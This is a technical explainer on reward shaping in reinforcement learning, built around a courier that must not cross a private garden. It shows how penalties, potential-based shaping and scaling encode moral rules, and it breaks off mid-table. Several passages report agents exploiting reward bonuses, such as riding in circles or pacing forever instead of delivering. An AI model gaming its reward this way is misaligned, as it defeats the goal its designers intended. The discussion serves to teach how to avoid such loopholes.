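# Reward transformations that keep the optimal policy but change what agents learn, and what this means for encoding moral rules

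## Turning a moral rule into a reward for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, computed by a function that the system's designer writes. A designer who wants the agent to respect a moral rule can write the rule into that function, most simply as a penalty for breaking it. The resulting reward function is an encoding of the rule, and one rule has many possible encodings. Quite a few of them make exactly the same behaviour best, but an agent may learn faster under one than under another, break the rule more often during training, or settle on a different suboptimal behaviour if training ends early.

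### States, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another (the transitions), and the reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The same is usually true of the reward, so the state must include any information a moral rule needs. A rule against trespass is easy to encode because the state already includes the agent's location, but a rule about keeping promises can be encoded only if the state records what the agent has promised.

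A policy is the agent's way of acting: for each state, the probability of each action. The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. According to Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends and favours reaching the goal sooner. One can also read it as a $1-\gamma$ chance that the process ends at the next step. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies.

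Take a courier standing at a gate with a parcel. The customer's door is two steps away through a private garden and three steps away by the street. The moral rule is that the courier may not cross the garden. Delivery pays 10, entering the garden costs 8, every other step pays nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The two routes then have these returns:

- garden: $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$
- street: $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$

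The best policy takes the street and so obeys the rule. Without the penalty the garden would be worth 9, and the best policy would trespass.

### How the agent learns

The courier starts out ignorant of these returns and has to learn from trips. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a table of Q-values. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

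$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the next action with the highest estimate. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Suppose all entries start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first step into the garden lowers the garden's entry at the gate to −4. The street's entry at the gate takes longer to change because the reward of 10 comes at the far end. The first street trip changes only the entry for the last step, the second also changes the entry for the step before it, and the third raises the entry at the gate to 1.01. After ten street trips, that entry is 7.66, below the true value of 8.1.

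A policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly. A set of parameters $\theta$ fixes the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and in the simplest version the agent finishes a trip, adds up the return $G$ that followed each action, and moves the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term gives the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return scales the size of the step. Averaged over many trips, these updates increase the expected return. Suppose a single parameter sets the courier's choice probabilities at the gate through the logistic function, starting at fifty-fifty, with $\alpha$ at 0.1. One street trip, with a return of 8.1, raises the probability of the street from 50 to 60 percent. One garden trip, with a return of 1, raises the probability of the garden from 50 to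 just over 51 percent.

Either kind of learner has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A Q-learner that always picked the highest entry would never enter the garden again after that first −4. That would do no harm here, but in general such an agent can permanently miss a better option. The standard remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and the best-looking action otherwise. With two actions and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the courier keeps entering the garden on 5 percent of trips, however bad the garden looks. Boltzmann exploration, which Murphy also describes, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its estimated value. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a courier with accurate Q-values would enter the garden about once in 1,200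 trips. A policy-gradient agent needs no separate exploration method, because it keeps sampling actions from its own probabilities.

Exploration in a board game raises no moral problem. But every exploratory step the courier takes into the garden violates the encoded rule, and the garden's owner has no reason to care that the courier was still in training.

### How researchers have written moral rules as rewards

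Writing the rule into the reward is the most common approach in the field. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed the literature up to January 2024 and sorted it by which part of the learning system each paper altered. They counted 22 entries for the reward function and 8 for the policy, the next most common.

Most encodings of this kind use penalties. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. Each such killing carries a penalty of 10, against a gain in game reward that they estimated at about 2.5, and there is no bonus for good conduct. They implemented this rule in three versions. One ends the episode at the first violation, another ends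 it once the penalties pass −30, and the last deducts the points and lets play continue. They also compared fixed penalties with other training methods, including a weighted sum of game reward and penalty, and an objective that scored each episode against a budget of violations. The methods were indistinguishable on average return and average violations. In the worst tenth of episodes, at equal average return and with a budget of one violation, the weighted sum led to 2.20 violations and the per-episode objective to 1.04. These objectives specify different goals, so the result does not test equivalent encodings, but it is a reason to be careful about judging a moral agent by its averages.

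A penalty deters an agent only if it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule. If the courier's reward for delivery were 100 instead of 10, the garden route would return 82 and the street route 81, so the best policy would be to trespass despite the penalty of 8. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) addresses this problem by giving a driving agent a penalty of 100 for deliberately swerving through a pedestrian to spare others, a figure chosen to exceed any reward the agent could earn. A second penalty grows with the expected number of injured, and a further term comes from a model trained on human preferences. These terms are meant to ensure that no weighting makes the swerve worthwhile. But the weight on the two explicit penalties is either 0 or 1, and at 0, the default, they have no effect.

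Other designers keep the moral signal separate from the task reward. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent receives a signal of 0 or −1 for compliance with a norm, and it learns Q-values for that signal separately from those for its ordinary goal.

Bonuses for compliance can backfire when an agent finds a way to collect them repeatedly. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) uses both bonuses and penalties, and derives them from human behaviour so that nobody has to list the rules. The agent receives a penalty when it leans towards an action that people in the data almost never take, and a bonus for an action that people usually take but it tends to neglect. In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, with sixteen babies in the way, five of them crying. The task reward depends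 only on the milk and the number of steps, so 48,620 different shortest routes score equally, whichever babies the robot runs over. With the bonuses and penalties added, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and it comforted more of them than the "humans" did.

Those humans were simulated walkers that followed the wanted rules 95 percent of the time, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a rule from clean data, but not that it can learn ethics from real people. The size of each penalty or bonus depends on how far the agent's current policy is from the human one. The reward therefore changes as the agent learns, but the theory of optimal policies set out above assumes a fixed reward function.

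Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and infers a whole reward function from demonstrations. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a well-known case in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The ordinary game gives 200 points for eating a scared ghost. The researchers inferred a second reward function from games in which the player did not eat the ghosts, trained a second policy on it, and used another algorithm to choose between the two policies at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the inferred rewards blend game points with moral penalties, which leaves no separate standard for judging whether a move is moral. The same objection applies to the courier's reward, which adds the reward for delivery and the penalty for trespass into one total.

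The approach has also been applied to language models. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training models with rewards for either utilitarian or deontological reasoning (roughly, reasoning from consequences or from duties). The models' preferences shifted towards the framework they were rewarded for using.

Some researchers doubt that the reward is the right place for a moral rule. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) argue that rewards and penalties often give only limited guarantees of the desired behaviour, that learned policies cope badly with exceptions and conflicts between norms, and that changing a rule means training again from scratch. Their Pac-Man agent learns the game as usual, while a separate program uses logic to check each move against an explicit list of norms and overrides any move that breaks one. This seems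 a sensible alternative for a rule as clear as "stay out of the garden", but somebody has to write the norms down in logic, which is the work Wu and Lin hoped to avoid.

### Why training stops short of the best policy

*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the optimal values with probability one, provided that the step sizes shrink appropriately and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The courier's world has only five states, yet after ten trips the courier's estimate for the street was still about 5 percent too low. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ states, too many for any agent to visit them all even once, and performance deteriorates quickly as the number of states or actions grows.

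Designers therefore replace the table with an approximation, usually a neural network, which applies what the agent learned in one state to similar ones. This makes large problems tractable but loses the guarantee. Murphy warns that Q-learning with approximation may diverge. Policy-gradient methods do converge for many common kinds of policy, but to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves and that may be well below the best. They can also be slow, because returns vary so much from one trip to the next. Rare rewards make learning harder with both methods, since an agent that almost never sees a delivery or a penalty has little to learn from. Training also costs money, and the Craftax agents stopped training because of the budget, after a billion steps each, or about three hours on a top-end graphics processor.

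A theorem about the optimal policy therefore describes an agent that training rarely produces. In the courier example, the garden route is worth 9 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 0.9 makes the street the best route. Penalties of 1, 8 and 100 all give the same best policy, as does replacing the penalty with a rule that ends the trip, unpaid, at the garden's edge. Potential-based shaping, the best known of the subtler changes that keep the best policy, adds a reward computed from a number assigned to each state.

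Suppose the Q-learner from before makes ten trips by each route and training then stops. With a penalty of 8, its estimates at the gate are 0.91 for the garden and 7.66 for the street, so it obeys the rule. With a penalty of 1, they are 7.90 for the garden and 7.66 for the street, so it trespasses. With this smaller penalty, the estimate for the street becomes the higher one only after the thirteenth trip by each route. Two encodings with the same best policy can therefore lead to different behaviour if training stops early.

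## Rewriting the reward without changing the best policy

Changing the size of a penalty is a crude way to rewrite an encoding. Designers more often use reward shaping, which makes up for rare rewards by also rewarding the agent for progress along the way. The idea comes from animal training. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

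Extra rewards can easily change which policy is best. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back therefore give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that finishes.

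The same thing can happen with a bonus for good conduct. Suppose the courier receives 2 for every step onto a square of the street, and can turn around. Delivering by the street is then worth 11.9, while pacing up and down the street forever is worth 20, so the courier obeys the rule but never delivers the parcel.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the original reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, and let $F(s,a,s')$ be the reward that the designer adds. The added reward is potential-based if there is a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, such that for every transition

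$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If $F$ has this form, then $R$ and $R+F$ have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities. Adding any other $F$ may make a suboptimal policy look best, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

A potential is a bit like height above sea level. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it again by descending. In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give the agent a bonus of 3 for each step forward, but they also take away 3 for each step back. A step forward followed by a step back now lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

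Under the theorem, the designer can choose almost any potential. Even one that rises in the wrong direction leaves the optimal policy unchanged. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already proved a similar result in operations research in 1975, under the name "transformation method".

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take any course of action through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up its shaping rewards, with the usual discounting:

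$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket contains $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The second contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third $-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, and the sum collapses to

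$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that does end, the designer normally removes it by giving end states a potential of zero. The shaped return $G'$ is then

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot alter which policy has the highest return. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route.

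The proof also explains what happens with loops, which were the problem in the bicycle example. With discounting, a loop of $n$ steps from $s$ back to $s$ collects $(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is positive if the potential is negative. But the loop also delays everything that follows, so the shaping rewards still to come, which would have been worth $-\Phi(s)$ in total, are multiplied by $\gamma^n$. The sum is $-\Phi(s)$ with or without the loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop may earn a positive shaping reward. The agent still cannot increase its total shaping reward by going round.

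The same argument works from any state, after any first action. Fix a policy $\pi$ and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Every course of action that begins in $s$ collects shaping rewards worth $-\Phi(s)$, including those that begin with a bad action, so

$$Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

This holds for the optimal policy too. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions in each state keep the same ranking and the same differences in value.

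Klassen proves the identity for optimal policies without adding up whole trips. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

We can subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$. Inside the expectation, we can then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ to the reward and subtract $\Phi(s')$ from each of the next Q-values, because the two changes cancel after discounting. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so $Q^* - \Phi$ must be the optimal Q-values of the shaped task.

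### Three encodings of the courier's rule

Encoding A is the original, which gives the courier a reward of −8 for entering the garden and 10 for delivery. The other two encodings are made by shaping A. The door, where the trip ends, always has potential 0.

Encoding B gives the garden a potential of 8.889 (8 divided by 0.9) and every other state a potential of 0. Two rewards change:

- entering the garden: $-8 + 0.9 \times 8.889 - 0 = 0$
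- delivering from the garden: $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 8.889 = 1.111$

Encoding C leaves the garden alone and gives the first street square a potential of 9 and the second a potential of 10. The rewards along the street become:

- gate to first street square: $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 0 = 8.1$
- first to second street square: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$
- second street square to door: $10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = 0$

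| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to garden | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Garden to door | 10 | 1.111 | 10 |
| Gate to first street square | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| First to second street square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second street square to door | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Return by the garden** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Return by the street** | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Under B the garden route returns $0 + 0.9 \times 1.111 = 1$, and under C the street route returns 8.1 immediately and 0 afterwards. These equal the returns under A because the gate has potential 0 in all three encodings. A courier that takes the garden with probability $p$ and the street otherwise also has the same expected return, $8.1 - 7.1p$, under all three.

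A is like a fine for trespass. Under B, the courier can walk through the garden without charge but then loses most of the fee for the parcel. Under C, the courier is paid the whole fee, discounted for the wait, as soon as he turns into the street. Someone who looked only at the reward for entering the garden would conclude that B contains no rule against trespass.

A designer could go further and set each potential equal to the value of its state under the best policy: 8.1 at the gate, 10 in the garden, and 9 and 10 on the street. Every step of the street route then has a reward of 0, as does delivery from the garden. The only nonzero reward left is for the wrong choice, entering the garden: $-8 + 9 - 8.1 = -7.1$, which is exactly how much worse the garden route is. The returns for the garden and street routes become −7.1 and 0, both 8.1 lower than before, because the gate now has a potential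 of 8.1.

Klassen recommends aiming for this potential because learning becomes easy when the best achievable value is zero everywhere. But a designer who already knew the potential's values would not need a learning agent, so in practice the designer guesses. For a grid on which moves succeed 80 percent of the time, Klassen's slides estimate the total reward for the rest of the journey as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

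### Additions that are safe in one environment only

The second half of the theorem is that, for any addition that is not potential-based, there is some environment and some original reward for which it changes the optimal policy. The same addition may leave the optimal policy unchanged in other cases. Bahrpeyma warns against reading this result as a requirement that all useful shaping rewards come from a potential.

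Raising the courier's penalty from 8 to 100, for example, adds −92 on entry to the garden and nothing anywhere else. Both routes run from the gate to the door, so a potential-based addition would have to change both returns equally. This one lowers only the garden route's return, so no potential can produce it. It still doesn't change the best policy in the courier's world, because the street was already the best route.

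Now suppose that roadworks close the street and the courier can wait at the gate for a reward of 0. Under encoding A, the garden route still returns 1, which beats waiting, so the best policy is to trespass. With a penalty of 100, the garden route returns −91, so the best policy is to wait, even though both penalties gave the same best policy while the street was open.

Encodings B and C both give the garden route a return of 1 here and waiting a return of 0, so, like A, they make trespassing the best policy. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards linked by shaping as equivalent even in an environment with different dynamics, so a designer who tests one encoding can rely on the others to have the same best policy. But if the rule was meant to hold even when the street is closed, A was a poor encoding of it, and B and C share the mistake because shaping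 preserves the original reward's best policy even when the designer never intended it.

The second half of the theorem depends on the designer not fully knowing the environment. The original proof assumes that, for all the designer knows, any action might lead from any state to any other, so the courier might step from the gate straight to the customer's door. Real designers know more than that. Jenner and colleagues prove the result under the weaker assumption that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, there could be two different actions that lead to them. This assumption still holds for a designer who knows the map of a grid but not the position of the walls, so potentials are still the only additions that are safe in every environment the designer considers possible. For a designer who knows the environment completely, the class of safe additions is larger, and Skalse,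 Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe it exactly in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

Rewards written by a language model often lack the form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim this invariance for its generated rewards, because they leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnating. A bonus that the agent can collect at every step may reward it for delaying the end of the task. A bonus it can collect only once is less dangerous, but can still change which policy is best.

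### Multiplying all the rewards

A simpler change that also preserves the best policy is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every return by that number. Doubling the rewards in encoding A gives a fee of 20, a penalty of 16, and returns of 2 and 16.2.

The multiplication must apply to the whole reward. Multiplying only the penalty by 12.5 repeats the earlier change from 8 to 100, and multiplying only the fee by 10 again makes trespass the best policy.

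Ng and colleagues describe this kind of change as familiar from utility theory, the economists' account of choice under risk, where multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any preference between gambles. Here, returns correspond to utilities, and shaping adds the constant. More precisely, Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment, two reward functions give the same preferences over all gambles between courses of action exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, shaping with a potential that has the same value in every starting state, and changes to rewards the agent can never reach.

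The constant should be added to the return, but designers are sometimes tempted to add it to each reward instead. In a task that never ends, this leaves the best policy unchanged, because adding $k$ to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential $-k/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that ends, a longer episode includes the constant more times, so adding it can change the best policy.

### A reward at the goal and a penalty per step

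There are two standard ways to reward an agent for reaching a goal quickly. One gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 before it, and relies on the discount factor to make earlier arrival worth more. The other gives a reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives. When the goal is the only end state, each reward can be turned into the other by shaping and scaling.

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, multiply the goal reward by 9 and give every state except the goal a potential of 10. The goal keeps potential 0. The rewards become:

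- a step that does not reach the goal: $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$
- the step that reaches the goal: $9 + 0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -1$

Every step, including the last, now gives a reward of $-1$. For other discount factors, the multiplier is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the potential is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so they are 99 and 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

We can check this with the returns, leaving out the garden rule for now. Under the goal reward, the two-step route has a return of 0.9 and the three-step route has 0.81. Multiplying by 9 gives 8.1 and 7.29, and subtracting the starting potential of 10 gives −1.9 and −2.71. Adding up the step penalties directly gives the same values, $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$ for the short route and $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$ for the long one.

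We can transform encoding A in the same way. We first multiply it by 0.9, so that the reward for delivery is 9 and the penalty for trespass is 7.2, and then add the potential of 10 to every state except the door. The courier now receives a penalty of 1 for each step and a further 7.2 for stepping into the garden. The street route returns −2.71 and the garden route −9.1. Delivering the parcel no longer earns a reward, but the routes rank the same as under A.

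Both conditions matter. If the trip can also end at the garden's edge, with no goal reward, then a reward of −1 per step makes the edge the better choice, with a return of −1 against −2.71 for the street. Under a goal reward, ending at the edge earns nothing, so the street is better. Without discounting, the required potential becomes infinite. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends a constant negative reward per step, summed without discounting, which it calls the "minimum-time specification". This has no goal-reward equivalent, because an undiscounted reward at the goal is worth the same however long the agent takes.

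### The ranking of policies and the path of learning

The theorem's proof also shows that shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it preserves the order of all policies, not just which ones are optimal. It also preserves the gaps between them, so a policy that falls 0.5 short of the best before shaping still falls 0.5 short afterwards. Scaling keeps the order but multiplies the gaps. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards order all policies in a given environment the same way only if they differ by some combination of shaping, scaling, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average reward.

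This matters because training often stops at a policy that is decent but not optimal. For that reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies, not only the top of it. In the courier's world, raising the penalty from 8 to 100 keeps the same best policy but can change how the others rank. With a penalty of 8, a courier that takes the garden scores 1 and one that waits at the gate forever scores 0. With a penalty of 100, the courier that takes the garden does far worse than the one that waits. Under A, B and C, the comparison always comes out the same way.

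The ordering ranks finished policies, but we can't infer from it the order in which an agent will find them. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether the shaped task has the same solution from whether it is easier to solve, and finds much less theory on the second question. Good potentials can substantially reduce learning time, according to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Parr adds that a terrible one can slow learning and waste exploration, though the damage is limited because the optimal policy survives. For Q-learning, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* describes the effect exactly, proving that shaping amounts to starting from different Q-values. Goal rewards and step penalties are equivalent, but they are not equally easy to learn from. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*,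 Koenig and Simmons prove that penalizing each action can make an otherwise intractable search tractable.

The three encodings already lead to different Q-values after the courier's first steps. The Q-learner from before starts with all its entries at zero and a step size of 0.5, and tries each way out of the gate once. Under A, its entries at the gate are then −4 for the garden and 0 for the street. Under C, they are −4 and 4.05. Under B, both are still 0, so the courier has learned nothing from crossing into the garden.

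## Checking that the guarantee holds

The theorem applies to the rewards the learner actually receives, summed the way the learner sums them. Training code can violate these assumptions in small ways, and the best policy may then change without any error message. The proof supplies a test, which is to record some finished trips, sum the rewards the learner received on each trip, discounted with its own $\gamma$, and subtract the trip's return under the original encoding. The result should be $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every trip from the same start, good or bad. For encodings B and C it should be 0, because the gate has potential 0. If two trips from the gate give different results, at least one of the following four conditions has failed.

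### Zero potential where a trip ends

The shaping rewards of an $N$-step trip sum to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the last state's potential remains in the return unless it is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first goal, which has no reward, whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1).

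The courier has only one end state, but a nonzero potential there can still change the best policy because the routes differ in length. Suppose the designer gives the door a potential of 100 and every other state 0. Delivery then earns an extra 90, which brings the return to 82 for the garden route and 81 for the street route, so the best policy is to trespass. This mistake is easy to make because a potential that measures closeness to the goal is naturally highest at the goal.

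Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping reward from the final transition, but that leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the sum, so the problem remains. The end state's potential has to be zero, and a learned potential won't automatically meet this condition. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains a potential on a model's judgements of which of two images is closer to the goal, and sets it to zero at end states by hand.

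The condition also applies when a step limit ends the run. According to Grześ's analysis, the state where a run stops needs potential zero in that run, though it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Under encoding B, for example, the courier is penalized when it leaves the garden rather than when it enters, so it avoids the penalty if time runs out while it is inside. With a potential of zero at the cut-off, the last step into the garden has a penalty of 8, as it does under A.

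*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) instead keeps the usual potential at the cut-off. Its agents cross a small grid within 324 steps, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, so the leftover term is at most about 4 percent of the largest potential. If the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the task, the potential there must be zero. The usual potential is correct if the learner treats the cut-off as an interruption and adds its own estimate of the return from the remaining steps, because that estimate already has the potential subtracted from it. The 4 percent bound is also less reassuring for a moral rule than for navigation, because an unpenalized step into the garden at the very end is still a violation even though it barely changes the discounted return from the start.

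With zero potentials at end states and a reward only at the goal, every finite run that misses the goal gets the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this problem and deliberately keeps nonzero potentials at end states to speed up learning, even though this may change the optimal policy. That may be reasonable for a robot looking for a room, but it is hard to justify when the optimal policy is supposed to obey a moral rule.

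Shaping can also make agents die more often during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rise towards zero at the goal, on a grid where stepping into lava ends the run. The potential jumps to zero when a run ends, so stepping into lava looks good at first. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. In the first 500,000 training steps, agents with the wider of two fields of view died in 53 percent of runs with this potential, 29 percent with a potential based on the shortest safe path, and 22.5 percent without shaping. The guarantee still held, since a run that ends in lava collects the same discounted shaping total as one that reaches the goal, but it doesn't limit how often the agent dies while learning.

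### A potential that changes during training

Designers may want to improve the potential as training goes on, but the early proofs assumed that it stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential at step $k$, the shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must be

$$F_k(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

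The formula uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. The agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on entering it, so the sum still reduces to $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ when the end state has potential zero.

Suppose the courier enters the garden while its potential is 8.889, so that entry carries no net penalty, and the program then lowers that potential to 0. For the guarantee to hold, the program must still subtract 8.889 from the reward when the courier leaves. If it subtracts the new value instead, delivery from the garden earns the full 10, and the garden route returns 9, which is more than the 8.1 from the street route.

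Stored experience makes this harder to get right. Many learners keep old transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Imagine that the buffer holds a garden trip from a time when the garden's potential was 0, and that the potential has since risen to 8.889. The program can treat the stored rewards in three ways:

| Potentials used for the stored trip | Entering the garden | Delivering | Return |
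|---|---|---|---|
| Both as recorded | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| Both recomputed | 0 | 1.111 | 1 |
| Only the arrival potential recomputed | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Bahrpeyma calls the last treatment mismatched and notes that no version of the theorem covers it. In the courier's case, it removes the whole penalty.

The other two treatments keep each trip's return correct, but both have problems. If the program keeps the recorded potentials, the learner may combine a free entry stored in one period with a full fee stored in another and get 9 again, even though every trip adds up to 1. If the program recomputes both potentials, all the stored rewards fit one encoding, but that encoding changes at the next update, so the Q-values the learner is trying to match keep changing even though the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time,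 which wastes experience. The review found no controlled comparison of these options.

Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after each update and cite the 2012 theorem for changing potentials in support. Bahrpeyma objects that their description doesn't settle whether they recompute the potentials of both states, and that if they do, the original theorem for fixed potentials applies at each moment instead. Müller and Kudenko's formula uses a single current potential for both states, which suggests that they recompute both. An agent that trains only on fresh trips avoids the problem with stored rewards, but its learning target still shifts when the potential changes.

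### The learner's own discount factor

The potentials cancel only if the shaping formula uses the same discount factor $\gamma$ as the learner. If the formula uses a different factor $\delta$, the agent receives an extra reward of $(\delta-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ at every step. The most tempting mistake is to set $\delta$ to 1 and reward the plain difference in potential. The agent then collects an extra $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ for each step it spends in a high-potential state.

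Suppose the courier can stand still on the street. Under encoding C, the second street square has a potential of 10. With plain differences, standing there gives a reward of $10 - 10 = 0$, and delivering the parcel also gives $10 - 10 = 0$, so the courier has no reason to deliver. If the designer had set that potential slightly too high, at 11, delivery would give $-1$ and standing still would give 0, so the best policy would never deliver. With the correct discount and the same potential of 11, standing still gives $-1.1$ per step, or $-11$ in total for an endless wait, so delivering is better. A bad guess at the potential can change the best policy if the formula uses the wrong discount, but not if the formula is correct.

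The opposite mistake is to judge correct shaping by undiscounted totals. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that with negative potentials, each step earns a small bonus of $(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the potential, even if the agent only turns on the spot. On one task, three of their ten runs with the shortest-path potential and the narrower view never learned. Runs that timed out there collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, while runs that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, the runs that reached the goal score higher, so the larger undiscounted totals don't show that the agents found a loophole. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised all the potentials by 1 except at the end states, which turned the per-step bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the bonus alone doesn't explain the failures, and their cause is still unknown.

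### No clipping after shaping

Some training programs cut every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, to stop large rewards from causing large updates. This can undo the shaping, because the potentials cancel only if the learner receives them in full. With that range, the courier's three encodings become:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate to garden | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Garden to door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
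| Gate to first street square | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First to second street square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
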